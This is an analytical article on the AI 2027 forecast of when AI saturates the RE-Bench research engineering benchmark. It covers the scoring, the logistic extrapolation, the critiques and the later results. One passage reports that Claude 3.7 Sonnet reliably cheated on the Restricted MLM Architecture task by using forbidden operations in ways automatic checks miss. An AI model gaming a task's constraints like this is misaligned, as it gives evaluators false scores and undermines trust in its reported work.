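# The AI 2027 forecast of when AI saturates RE-Bench

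## What RE-Bench measures and what the forecast predicts

AI 2027 is a scenario, dated April 2025, of how artificial intelligence might develop over the next several years. Its supplement on timelines, *Timelines Forecast* (2025), is by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Nikola Jurkovic of Harvard University and the forecasting group FutureSearch. *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that does all the coding work of the company's best engineer, far faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods starts with an earlier and more measurable event, the saturation of RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters define saturation as AI reaching an average score of 1.5 at no more than the cost of a human. They fitted a curve to past scores and got a date in 2026, though Lifland's own estimate allows for a much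 later one.

### The tasks and their scores

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built RE-Bench to compare AI agents with human experts at work that engineers in AI companies do, such as writing training scripts and speeding up code. (Jurkovic, a part-time intern at METR, is among the benchmark's authors.) The benchmark has seven open-ended tasks. In each, a contestant receives starting code and a goal, and keeps improving the result until time runs out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists the tasks with their raw scores. The last column shows which tasks the forecast uses.

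| Task | Goal | Raw score | In the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise LLM Foundry | Speed up a finetuning script without changing its behaviour | Log of the running time | Yes |
| Optimise a Kernel | Write fast GPU code for a prefix sum | Log of the running time | Yes |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model with scrambled embeddings | log(loss − 1.5) on web text | Yes |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best settings for a large training run from much smaller ones | Loss achieved plus error in the predicted loss | No |
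| Restricted MLM Architecture | Build a text-prediction model without division or exponentiation | log(loss − 1.5) on web text | No |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a chatbot | Win rate against two other models | Yes |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems in Rust | Share of 175 problems solved | Yes |

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) bases its human comparison on 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. Some came from METR's professional network and had worked at companies such as Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, some were graduate students in machine learning, and others had come through a hiring process with a coding test. The experts scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat METR's reference solution in 24%.

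Seconds, losses and win rates cannot go into one average as they stand, so METR rescales each result. The starting code gets 0 and an engineer's reference solution gets 1. Optimise LLM Foundry shows how this works. The raw score is the logarithm of the time that the contestant's script takes to finetune a model on 1,000 data points. If the starting script takes S seconds, the reference solution R seconds and the contestant's script T seconds, then

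normalised score = (log S − log T) / (log S − log R).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting script takes 400 seconds and the reference solution takes 100. Cutting the time to 200 seconds scores 0.5, because the script is then twice as fast, while the reference solution is four times as fast, and log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. Matching the reference scores 1, reaching 50 seconds scores 1.5, and reaching 25 seconds scores 2. Because the scale is logarithmic, each halving of the time adds 0.5. The benchmark score is the average of these normalised scores across the tasks.

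Much of the difficulty comes from the requirement that the script's behaviour not change. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes an AI agent working on what appears to be the same task. The agent read the configuration files and raised the batch size, but got no valid score because the finetuned model's weights differed too much from those the original script produces. It then undid a change to the learning rate and eventually found a valid solution by trial and error.

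### Best-of-k and the two missing tasks

METR can also raise an AI's score by running it on a task many times and keeping only the highest-scoring attempt, a procedure known as best-of-k, where k is the number of attempts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), a survey of predictions that included RE-Bench, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) had 128 half-hour attempts at each task, and its best scores averaged 0.61 at a cost of about $1,300.

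The forecast allows an AI to make several attempts at a RE-Bench task and keep the one with the best score. The human experts could also see the scoring metric, such as the loss or the running time, while they worked, so choosing by score gives the AI no information that the humans lacked. On many benchmarks, choosing the best attempt this way would be an unfair advantage. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, Binksmith and colleagues accept only a single attempt, because an engineer with a real bug has no access to the tests that decide whether the fix is right.

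FutureSearch's forecasters point out that the AI agents called the scoring function 25 or 37 times an hour, depending on the agent, while the human experts called it 3.4 times an hour. They add that a substantial part of the agents' performance came from adjusting the initial parameters. This may also be why the result of the comparison depends on how much time each side has. Wijk and colleagues found that the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

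Best-of-k is also why the forecast leaves out Scaling Law Experiment. The contestant has to predict good settings for a training run too large to try, and a model can succeed at this by luck. With enough attempts, one guess will probably be good, and best-of-k keeps that one.

The forecast excluded Restricted MLM Architecture for a different reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model on RE-Bench when the forecast appeared, reliably cheated at the task, and METR had not found a prompt that made it attempt the task honestly. Kwa and colleagues say that models sometimes use the forbidden operations in a roundabout way that an automatic check cannot detect. They add that this did not meaningfully affect their own results, which are based on 170 tasks. It would have a much larger effect on an average over seven tasks.

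### Where humans and AI stood

Lifland and Jurkovic put the median expert's score at 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the 90th percentile at around 1.22. The best AI result at the time was roughly 0.6, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with best-of-k. This was close to the median expert's eight-hour score and less than half the score that the forecast predicts AI will reach.

The two-hour figure of 0.12 is in some doubt, since Binksmith and colleagues give 0.05. Their survey covers all seven tasks and the forecast uses only five, but that may not explain the difference, because the eight-hour median and 90th percentile in the two sources match to two decimals. The forecast probably took its eight-hour figures from the seven-task data, and the source of the 0.12 is unclear. The doubt about the two-hour median matters little, because the forecasters don't use it for the starting point or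 the threshold. The likely mismatch at eight hours matters slightly more, because it would mean that the human scores describe seven tasks and the AI scores five.

### Why 1.5

METR's paper on the benchmark estimates a range for each task's ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic averaged the midpoints of the seven ranges and got 1.67. They then set saturation at 1.5, to be conservative and to make sure it was reachable. Binksmith and colleagues describe the ceilings as estimates of what a human could achieve with a week's work, and put the maximum without a time limit at around 2.0. Lifland and Jurkovic assume the same maximum for their curve.

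The margin between 1.5 and 1.67 may be smaller than it looks, because the 1.67 average includes the two tasks that the forecast drops. Lifland and Jurkovic list the seven midpoints without matching them to tasks. If they follow the order of the table above, the dropped tasks have ceilings of 1.575 and 2.335, and the remaining five average 1.55. Of those five, only Optimise a Kernel, at 2.30, would have a ceiling above 1.5, so an AI could saturate the benchmark within these estimates only by coming close to the ceiling on nearly every task. The order is a guess, however, and if the dropped tasks have a different pair of midpoints, the remaining five could average anywhere from about 1.4 to 1.8.

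The forecasters estimate that a score of 1.5 beats more than about 95% of the expert runs and is roughly what the best human would average with eight hours for each task. No one has measured that average. The nearest figure is 1.27, which Binksmith and colleagues report for the best of eight human runs at eight hours each. Given that figure, it is not obvious that any single person would average 1.5, so the threshold may be more demanding than "best human" implies.

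The saturation score of 1.5 is far above what people usually mean by expert-human level. When METR grades a RE-Bench run as pass or fail, the run passes if it reaches the average score of experts who spent seven to nine hours on the task. An AI can therefore pass every task and still be far from saturation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table of METR's published runs, shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet passing in 3% of cases and the much later Claude Opus 4.6 in 97%. These pass rates don't measure how close any run came to 1.5.

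The cost condition comes from the rules of the same survey. The AI may use tools, scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it run code and see the results) and repeated attempts, but no more computing power than one could buy with the wages of a human who does the task to the same level. It must also have no systematic advantage over the experts, such as internet access that they lacked. The survey estimates that a median eight-hour human run costs about $1,500, including GPU rental, and that the best of eight costs about $10,000. It gives no figure for a score of 1.5 because so few human runs reached it. The survey also notes that hiring one very good engineer might be a cheaper way to get a high score than paying for eight runs and keeping the best. The condition therefore rules out unlimited spending on computing power but does not set an exact budget for saturation.

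### From saturation to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic's best guess is that an AI that saturates RE-Bench would sometimes manage several hours of work with little help, but would still need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks. They do not expect it to replace engineers. The benchmark's tasks are small and self-contained. A solution typically changes about 250 lines of code, in files that total about 500 lines, and requires little background knowledge.

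A superhuman coder has to do far more than saturate RE-Bench. The forecast defines it as a system that would let a company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent would complete coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, in any area where the company's researchers have expertise. The definition covers implementing experiments but not choosing which ones to run.

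The forecasters call their method "benchmarks and gaps". They start from the date of saturation and list what a saturating AI would still lack. The first gap is in time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An AI with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take such a person an hour. Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter. The forecast uses the 80% level, and to close the gap the AI must go from tasks of a few hours to tasks of about a month.

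The next gaps are handling large codebases, working without ready-made feedback, running several interacting projects, and mastering the specialised skills of frontier AI development. The remaining gaps are cost and speed, and an allowance for whatever the list has missed. For each gap, the forecasters define a milestone strictly harder than the one before and estimate how many months it would take to reach at the 2024 pace of AI progress. They add up the months and adjust the total, mainly for the help that AI will give to AI research and for the lead that companies' internal models have over their public ones. In April 2025, the median date for the superhuman coder was 2028 with Lifland's estimates, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's.

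## The logistic curve fitted to past scores

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the date of saturation by fitting a logistic curve to the highest RE-Bench score that any AI had reached at each point in time. A logistic curve rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling, and scores on other benchmarks have often followed this pattern. With a ceiling of about 2.0, the curve reaches 1.5 sometime in 2026. The forecasters had to assume the ceiling because the scores were still too low to show where they would level off, and much of the dispute over the fit is about that assumption.

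### The data and the assumptions

The record scores are best-of-k results with a time budget of 16 hours per task. If the budget covers all attempts together, an AI could use it for 32 half-hour attempts or eight two-hour ones. Lifland and Jurkovic plot the records but do not list them in their text. The closest published figures come from Binksmith and colleagues, whose survey covers all seven tasks and includes results with larger budgets.

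| AI | Release | Attempts per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) | June 2024 | 128 of half an hour | 0.39 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 16 of two hours | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | October 2024 | 128 of half an hour | 0.61 |

On these figures, the record rose by 50% in three months and then barely changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, still scored roughly 0.6 on the forecast's five tasks.

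The forecasters set the curve's lower bound at 0, the score of the unchanged starting code. They drew the upper bound at random from a normal distribution centred on 2.0. Its standard deviation is 0.25, so about two thirds of the assumed upper bounds lie between 1.75 and 2.25. Each upper bound gives a different curve through the same records, and so a different date for reaching 1.5.

### From scores to a date

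The formula for the curve is

s(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − m))),

where s(t) is the score at time t, L is the ceiling, k sets how fast the curve rises, and m is the date when the score is half the ceiling and rising fastest. Rearranging gives

ln(s / (L − s)) = k(t − m).

The left-hand side, the log-odds, is the logarithm of the ratio of the distance the score has covered to the distance left to the ceiling. The right-hand side is a straight line in t, so the log-odds rise by the same amount, k, every year. The time the score takes to get from one value to another is therefore the difference in log-odds divided by k.

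With a ceiling of 2.0, a score of 0.6 has log-odds of ln(0.6/1.4) = −0.85, and a score of 1.5 has log-odds of ln(1.5/0.5) = 1.10. The difference is 1.95, so the rise from 0.6 to 1.5 would take 1.95 years if k were 1 per year.

A lower ceiling makes the log-odds distance longer, because 1.5 is then closer to the ceiling. But the distance alone does not give a date, since refitting the curve with a new ceiling also changes k. The last column of the next table shows the combined effect in an invented example where the record took exactly one year to go from 0.3 to 0.6.

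| Ceiling L | Share of assumed ceilings below L | Log-odds distance from 0.6 to 1.5 | Years from 0.6 to 1.5 in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 84% | 1.70 | 2.0 |
| 2.00 | 50% | 1.95 | 2.2 |
| 1.75 | 16% | 2.44 | 2.6 |
| 1.67 | 9% | 2.76 | 2.9 |
| 1.55 | 4% | 3.86 | 4.0 |
| 1.40 | 1% | never reaches 1.5 | never |

Lifland and Jurkovic report that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moves the saturation date by around half a year. The example agrees fairly well when the ceiling drops from 2.0 to 1.75, which delays saturation by a little over five months. Below that, the delay grows quickly. The smaller drop from 1.75 to 1.55 adds more than a year, and with a ceiling of 1.5 or less, the curve never reaches saturation. About 2% of the assumed ceilings are that low.

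With a ceiling of 2.0, the logistic curve is close to a straight line between scores of 0.6 and 1.5. Its slope, k·s·(1 − s/L), is 0.42k at a score of 0.6, 0.50k at 1.0 and 0.375k at 1.5. The 2026 date therefore depends on scores continuing to rise at about the pace the fit gives for early 2025. With a ceiling of 1.67, the slope falls from 0.38k at 0.6 to 0.15k at 1.5, so progress slows sharply before saturation.

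The graph also shows an 80% interval. Titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who published a long critique of the forecast in June 2025, reads it as early 2026 to early 2027. The interval reflects only uncertainty about the ceiling, and the forecasters say it does not represent their actual beliefs. The middle 80% of the assumed ceilings run from 1.68 to 2.32. Each 0.25 shifts the date by half a year, so the interval should be about 1.3 years wide, which is close to titotal's reading.

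The interval does not account for errors in the measured scores, the small number of records, or the possibility that progress will not follow a logistic curve. Lifland thought the extrapolation included too little uncertainty, according to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters' reply of December 2025. The forecast's simulation uses his own, much wider range of dates instead of the curve's.

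### The dispute over the ceiling

titotal extracted the scores from the graph and fitted a logistic curve without fixing the ceiling in advance. The resulting curve levelled off near the scores that AI had already reached, which would mean that RE-Bench was almost at its maximum in early 2025. titotal did not believe this. The point of the exercise was that one cannot usually tell from the data where a logistic curve will level off until the curve has clearly passed its midpoint.

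While the score s is far below the ceiling L, the difference L − s hardly changes, so the curve looks like exponential growth. A curve with a high ceiling and a late midpoint can then run through almost the same points as one with a lower ceiling and an earlier midpoint. With a ceiling of 2.0, the midpoint is at a score of 1.0, well above any AI score at the time. The few records also included a jump followed by a pause, and a fitting program can easily treat such a pause as the top of the curve.

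A dispute over METR's time-horizon data arises from the same difficulty. METR reported that logistic fits put the midpoint far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve to the same data and found that the midpoint had already passed. The disagreement shows that an S-curve fit can settle little about the future when the data do not clearly show the bend. It is not evidence that AI progress has slowed.

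Lifland replied to titotal, also in June 2025, that a fit with a maximum of 0.5 deserves no weight, because the reference solutions score 1.0 and there was reason to think much higher scores were possible. He agreed that the ceiling of 2.0 was a guess or estimate, but thought a fit that used one was better than no fit.

Lifland is right that the free fit gives an impossible answer, because a score of 1.0 is attainable by definition and some of the human experts reached it. However, his reply rules out only very low ceilings. The best of eight human runs averaged 1.27, so the ceiling is presumably at least about that high. The scores available in April 2025 did not exclude a ceiling of 1.4, at which AI would never reach saturation.

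titotal used 1.4 as an example for exactly this reason. The forecasters had written that changing the ceiling "doesn't change the forecast much", and titotal objected that they had tried only values from 1.75 to 2.25, all comfortably above the threshold of 1.5. They have since added the words "within this range" to the sentence. The correction matters, because even 1.67, the average of METR's ceiling estimates, lies outside the range. Their distribution does allow for ceilings that low, but gives them only about a 9% chance.

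A ceiling of 1.4 is also plausible, since METR's estimates for the five tasks in the forecast could average as low as 1.4. But those estimates are for a human with a week to work, and an AI might do better.

titotal also wrote that the forecasters had basically no evidence for the figure of 2.0. This goes too far. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that they based it on METR's estimates and on the scores that human experts had already achieved. Binksmith and colleagues also give 2.0 for work without a time limit, against 1.5 to 1.8 for a week's work, but Lifland co-wrote their survey, so it is not independent support.

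The curve describes AI scores under a 16-hour budget, so the figure without a time limit may not be the right ceiling for it. An AI can try many more ideas in 16 hours than a human can, so the human estimate for a week may be too low. But some improvements depend on long training runs or on insights that more attempts would not provide. A ceiling somewhat below 2.0 seems at least as defensible, and it would make the forecast date later.

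The 2026 date therefore depends on a judgement about the benchmark as well as on past scores. That judgement is reasonable, but the data available in April 2025 could not confirm it.

### A rival extrapolation

Lifland and Jurkovic also link to a paper that they say "forecasts RE-Bench hitting 1 in 2027". They think its data probably made it too conservative. The paper is very likely *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025). Its central forecast for a score of 1.0 is around December 2026, just before the year given in the supplement.

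Pimpale and colleagues predict benchmark scores in two steps instead of fitting them directly against time. They first predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two AI models' answers and choose the better one. The rating, called Elo after the system used in chess, has risen roughly in a straight line with the release dates of the leading models. They then use an S-curve to convert the rating into a benchmark score. For RE-Bench, they fix the curve's ceiling at 1.67, the average of METR's estimates.

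They also tested how well such methods would have predicted past results, using 38 models and six benchmarks that consist mostly of questions with set answers. Fitting an S-curve directly to release dates, which is essentially what the AI 2027 forecasters did, gave a typical error of 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the Elo rating as an intermediate step reduced this to 0.095. The result slightly favours the two-step method, but the researchers treated the maximum score on these benchmarks as known. Some of the test periods were also as short as two months, and none required predictions more than a year ahead.

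Pimpale and colleagues had RE-Bench scores for eight models, ranging from 0.15 to 0.51. They forecast a score of 0.73 by January 2026 and 1.0 around December 2026. They give no date for 1.5, but the log-odds formula gives a rough estimate. With their ceiling, the log-odds rise by 0.65 in the 11 months it takes to go from 0.73 to 1.0. Reaching 1.5 requires a further rise of 1.78, which at the same pace would take until about the middle of 2029.

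This is roughly three years later than the AI 2027 curve. Keeping the two forecast scores but raising the ceiling to 2.0 makes the date only about eight months earlier, in late 2028, so most of the gap must come from the data or the method rather than the lower ceiling.

METR supplied the eight scores and said that it had not put much effort into elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model through better prompts, tools and software. In these data, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.46 and the October version scored 0.51. In the best-of-128 results that Binksmith and colleagues report, they scored 0.39 and 0.61. That gain is more than four times as large, and a curve fitted to such results will rise much faster. The June version scored higher in METR's data, despite the weaker elicitation, so the two sets of scores must also differ in other ways.

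Pimpale and colleagues' two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs, suggest how much elicitation can matter. The forecast based only on their own simple setup reaches a 90% success rate in January 2028, and the one that also uses the best published results reaches it around March 2026. They made no high-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench because no public data existed, and they warn that their estimates might be too conservative. They add that their method does not account for models like OpenAI's o1, which improve their answers by using more computing power to reason first.

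Their 95% interval for reaching a score of 1.0, August 2025 to May 2033, is also far wider than the interval on the AI 2027 graph. They kept the ceiling fixed and repeated the fit 10,000 times on random resamples of the data, whereas the AI 2027 forecasters kept the data fixed and varied the ceiling. The widths are not directly comparable because the two intervals cover different scores and different probabilities, but a range of nearly eight years suggests that having so few scores adds much more uncertainty than the AI 2027 graph shows.

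Lifland and Jurkovic were right to call the rival forecast by Pimpale and colleagues conservative. It predicted a best score of about 0.73 at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives 1.13.

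## The forecasters' own dates and how the model used them

Each run of the simulation behind the superhuman coder forecast draws a saturation date at random from a range the forecasters chose by judgement, rather than taking it from the fitted curve. Jurkovic's range has a median of December 2025. Lifland's range, which FutureSearch also used, has a median of October 2026 and extends into the 2030s.

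### The ranges and their medians

Lifland and Jurkovic give each range as the 80% interval of a lognormal distribution. The distribution applies to the waiting time from a start date, so the median wait is the geometric mean of the waits to the two ends of the interval:

median wait = √(wait to the early end × wait to the late end).

The simulations started from the forecast's publication date, which *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives as 1 April 2025. Lifland's interval runs from 153 to 2,101 days after that date. The median wait is √(153 × 2,101), or about 567 days, which puts the median date at 20 October 2026. Jurkovic's interval runs from 122 to 579 days, so the median wait is 266 days and the median date is 23 December 2025.

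| | Lifland and FutureSearch | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% interval | 1 September 2025 to 1 January 2031 | 1 August 2025 to 1 November 2026 |
| Median | October 2026 | December 2025 |
| Peak of the distribution | October 2025 | October 2025 |
| Chance of saturation before 2026 | 24% | 52% |
| Chance of saturation after 2026 | 45% | 7% |

titotal put the median time to saturation at about 1.8 years for Lifland and 1 year for Jurkovic. Both figures match these medians if titotal counted from the beginning of 2025.

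The two distributions peak in the same month even though their medians are ten months apart. A lognormal distribution has a long tail on the late side, and Lifland's wide interval makes that tail much longer.

The median also depends on the start date. titotal suspected that the code takes the current date from the computer's clock. If so, running it on 1 July 2025 with the same interval would have moved Lifland's median four months earlier, to June 2026, without any new evidence about AI.

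### The dispute over the unused curve

Lifland and Jurkovic departed from the curve because they expected it to overestimate the pace of progress slightly. Their reason was that METR had reported no new record on RE-Bench in the first quarter of 2025.

The lack of a new record is a reason to choose later dates than the curve's. Lifland's median is a little later than the middle of the curve's interval, which runs from early 2026 to early 2027. Jurkovic's median falls before that interval begins, so the lack of a new record cannot explain it, and the supplement gives no other explanation.

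titotal went through the code and found nothing in it that uses RE-Bench scores or the curve. The saturation date comes from a variable that each forecaster sets by hand. Anyone else can do the same, since the code reads its parameters from a file that users can edit, as Jurkovic and Lifland explain in *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*.

titotal at first called this the most clear-cut falsehood in the write-up, believing that it did not mention the hand-set dates at all. They were in fact in a table just below the curve. titotal then withdrew the word "falsehood" and apologised, but still thought that the write-up implied that the curve fed into the simulation.

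The forecasters disagreed. They pointed out that they had published, next to the dates, their reason for adjusting the curve, and that the dates differed between forecasters, which would have been impossible if everyone had used the curve's output. But they accepted that the explanation was not fully clear, which Lifland attributed to a lack of polish. They have since added a sentence describing the dates as "informed by but not only derived from" the curve, and a disclaimer that the whole forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

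Lifland also strongly favours adjusting a model's output by judgement when there is reason to think the extrapolation is wrong. His view that the curve understated the uncertainty justifies a wider range than the curve's, but it does not support Jurkovic's range, which is only slightly wider and centres on an earlier date.

Using the curve would have moved the median saturation date a few months earlier for Lifland and about half a year later for Jurkovic. It would have changed Lifland's late dates more, since the curve's interval ends about four years before his.

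### A check against time horizons

In the same model, Lifland and Jurkovic estimate what time horizon an AI will have when it saturates RE-Bench and how fast time horizons are growing. One can calculate another saturation date from these two estimates.

Lifland's best guess was that an AI that saturated RE-Bench would succeed at 60% of tasks that take a top human expert eight hours. He guessed that for the AI to succeed at 80%, the tasks would have to be about 3.5 times shorter, or roughly 2.5 hours.

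In March 2025 the leading AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Reaching 2.5 hours requires a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings. The forecasters' median doubling time was 4.5 months, so the increase would take 15 months and end in June 2026. That is about six months after Jurkovic's median and four months before Lifland's.

Jurkovic's date requires a doubling time of about 2.8 months, and Lifland's requires about 5.8 months. Both are within the forecasters' 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, so despite the mismatch, neither date contradicts the rest of the model outright.

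However, the two horizons use different scales. METR's 15 minutes is relative to the people it hired to attempt its tasks, while the 2.5 hours is relative to top experts, who work faster. In a note added in December 2025, the forecasters suggested that the same AI's horizon would be perhaps five times longer on METR's scale, which would raise the horizon at saturation from 2.5 hours to about 12.5.

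The next table shows the effect of this correction. The last column uses the forecasters' "superexponential" case, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave this case a 45% chance, and Jurkovic gave it 40%.

| 80% horizon at saturation | Date with a constant doubling time | Date if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | June 2026 | April 2026 |
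| 12.5 hours | April 2027 | November 2026 |

With the correction, Lifland's date of October 2026 looks reasonable, because it requires a doubling about every 3.4 months, close to the 3.5 months METR measured from 2024 onwards. Jurkovic's date requires a doubling about every 1.7 months, which is faster than the fast end of his own interval. The check is therefore mainly evidence against Jurkovic's range.

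titotal also raised a more basic objection. The data on time horizons run up to the present, so a model could extend them from there. By starting at saturation instead, the forecasters had to guess the date of a future event, then the time horizon at that date, the doubling time, and how much AI would be speeding up AI research. titotal saw no benefit in this.

The forecasters lowered their median estimate of the doubling time from 4.5 months to 3 at saturation, partly because growth might be superexponential. But they applied the lower figure to every run, including those that assumed steady growth. Closing the time-horizon gap takes about five doublings, so this cut seven or eight months from the time needed at the 2024 pace. The forecasters agreed that the method was not ideal, but thought keeping the doubling time the same would have made little difference to the results.

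Lifland largely accepted the broader point. In June 2025 he called it plausible that RE-Bench did not belong in the model. He said the step was partly left over from a version that predated METR's paper on time horizons. In the December reply, the forecasters said they "basically agree" that the RE-Bench section had no point, and blamed a lack of time.

### How much the saturation date matters

The model adds the time needed to cross the remaining gaps to the saturation date, so delaying saturation by six months in every run delays the superhuman coder by about six months. The delay can be somewhat longer in runs that continue past 2028, because modeled growth in computing power and research staff slows around then.

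Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, 44 months after publication. About 19 of those months come before his median date for RE-Bench saturation. The time to saturation is a large part of the typical wait for the superhuman coder, but it accounts for much less of the disagreement and uncertainty about its length.

FutureSearch's forecasters used the same saturation range as Lifland, but their median for the superhuman coder was January 2032, about three years later than his. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* describes the saturation date as a rough point of agreement. The forecasters disagreed mainly about how long AI would take to learn to work without ready-made feedback. FutureSearch allowed 18.3 months for this, 14 more than the other forecasters. It also allowed 8 more months for handling large codebases and 7 more for reducing cost and increasing speed.

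In May 2025, Lifland moved his median to March 2030 without changing the saturation range. The biggest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, added eight months.

The gaps also explain most of the very late dates. Lifland's 80% interval for saturation ends in January 2031, while his original interval for the superhuman coder extends beyond 2050. Better evidence about RE-Bench could have narrowed the early part of the forecast, but most of the superhuman coder range would have remained.

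### What replaced the RE-Bench step

The forecasters dropped RE-Bench from their next model, published in December 2025. The new model starts from the present and extends the trend in METR's time horizons, with an optional adjustment for whatever the horizons don't measure. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI useful enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

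The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the difference to assuming smaller speedups in AI research before coding is fully automated. The later forecast is therefore not evidence that the old saturation dates were too early.

By mid-2026 the forecasters were also unhappy with relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

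In the simplest version of the uplift method, the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means no speedup. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI 2027 authors, estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in the first half of 2028.

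This method depends just as much on judgement, although it needs no benchmark ceiling. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise between such sources.

### Other forecasts of RE-Bench scores

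The survey by Binksmith and colleagues closed in January 2025, more than two months before AI 2027 appeared. Its 421 respondents gave a median forecast of 1.1 for the best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025, close to the measured 1.13.

Epoch AI reports that most respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, but usually no more than five years. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The respondents were not a cross-section of AI experts. Some forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the theoretical maximum that Epoch AI calculates from METR's estimates, probably because they had not considered that there was a maximum. Those who forecast 1.2 or more tended to argue that companies would optimise heavily for such tasks and that the tasks suited reasoning models.

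The survey did not ask when AI would reach 1.5, but the logistic formula can extend its median forecast. A rise from 0.6 to 1.1 during 2025 leads to 1.5 around November 2026 with a ceiling of 2.0, or around March 2027 with a ceiling of 1.67. The survey therefore supports Lifland's median much better than Jurkovic's, which has AI reaching 1.5 at about the time the typical respondent expected 1.1.

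Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from its users, hosted the same question twice. In Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024), 16 forecasters arrived at 0.93. Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2025) was open for eight days in February 2025 as part of a set from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, and its ten forecasters arrived at 1.45, almost the saturation score. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because so few people took part.

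Metaculus users have also directly predicted when an AI will score 1.5. In August 2025, only 13 people had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025). Their median date was 31 March 2027, and the middle half of their answers ran from September 2026 to October 2027. By late October, the median was 30 July 2027 and the middle half extended to September 2028.

The Metaculus question allows any time budget from 8 to 32 hours, and its wording omits the AI 2027 condition on cost. Saturation should be easier to reach without that condition, yet Metaculus users, who had several more months of evidence, gave a later median than either forecaster. Lifland's range implies a 40% chance of a date after March 2027, which fits the users' August answer fairly well, while Jurkovic's implies about 5%.

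## Scores measured since the forecast

As of early December 2026, the highest known published RE-Bench score was 1.27, below the 1.5 that counts as saturation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that score for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Until that result, scores had risen at about the pace of the fitted curve. Companies have since released much stronger models, and some of them may well be able to reach 1.5, but without a published score there is no way to tell whether or when AI reached saturation.

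### The published scores

| AI | Reported | Tester | Tasks | Time per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Five | 32 hours | Above the median expert |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Five | 32 hours | 1.04 or 1.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Deep Think) | February 2026 | Google DeepMind | Not stated | Not stated | 1.27 |

The first result came in the same month as the forecast. Binksmith and colleagues quote METR's finding that OpenAI's o4-mini beat the median human expert on average across five tasks. They had to read the score off a graph, so there is no exact figure. The median expert scored 0.66 in eight hours. If that is the median METR meant, o4-mini scored at least slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.6.

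Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests on five of the seven RE-Bench tasks. The company left out Finetune GPT-2 for QA and Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest because they require internet access. It gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other tasks.

To estimate the best score from 16 attempts, the testers made 24 runs, repeatedly drew random samples of 16 from them, and kept the highest score in each sample. They drew with replacement, so the same run could appear more than once in a sample. The chance that a sample includes the best of the 24 runs is 1 − (23/24)¹⁶, or about 49%. The result is an estimate of what 16 attempts would typically achieve, and is usually lower than the best score in all 24 runs.

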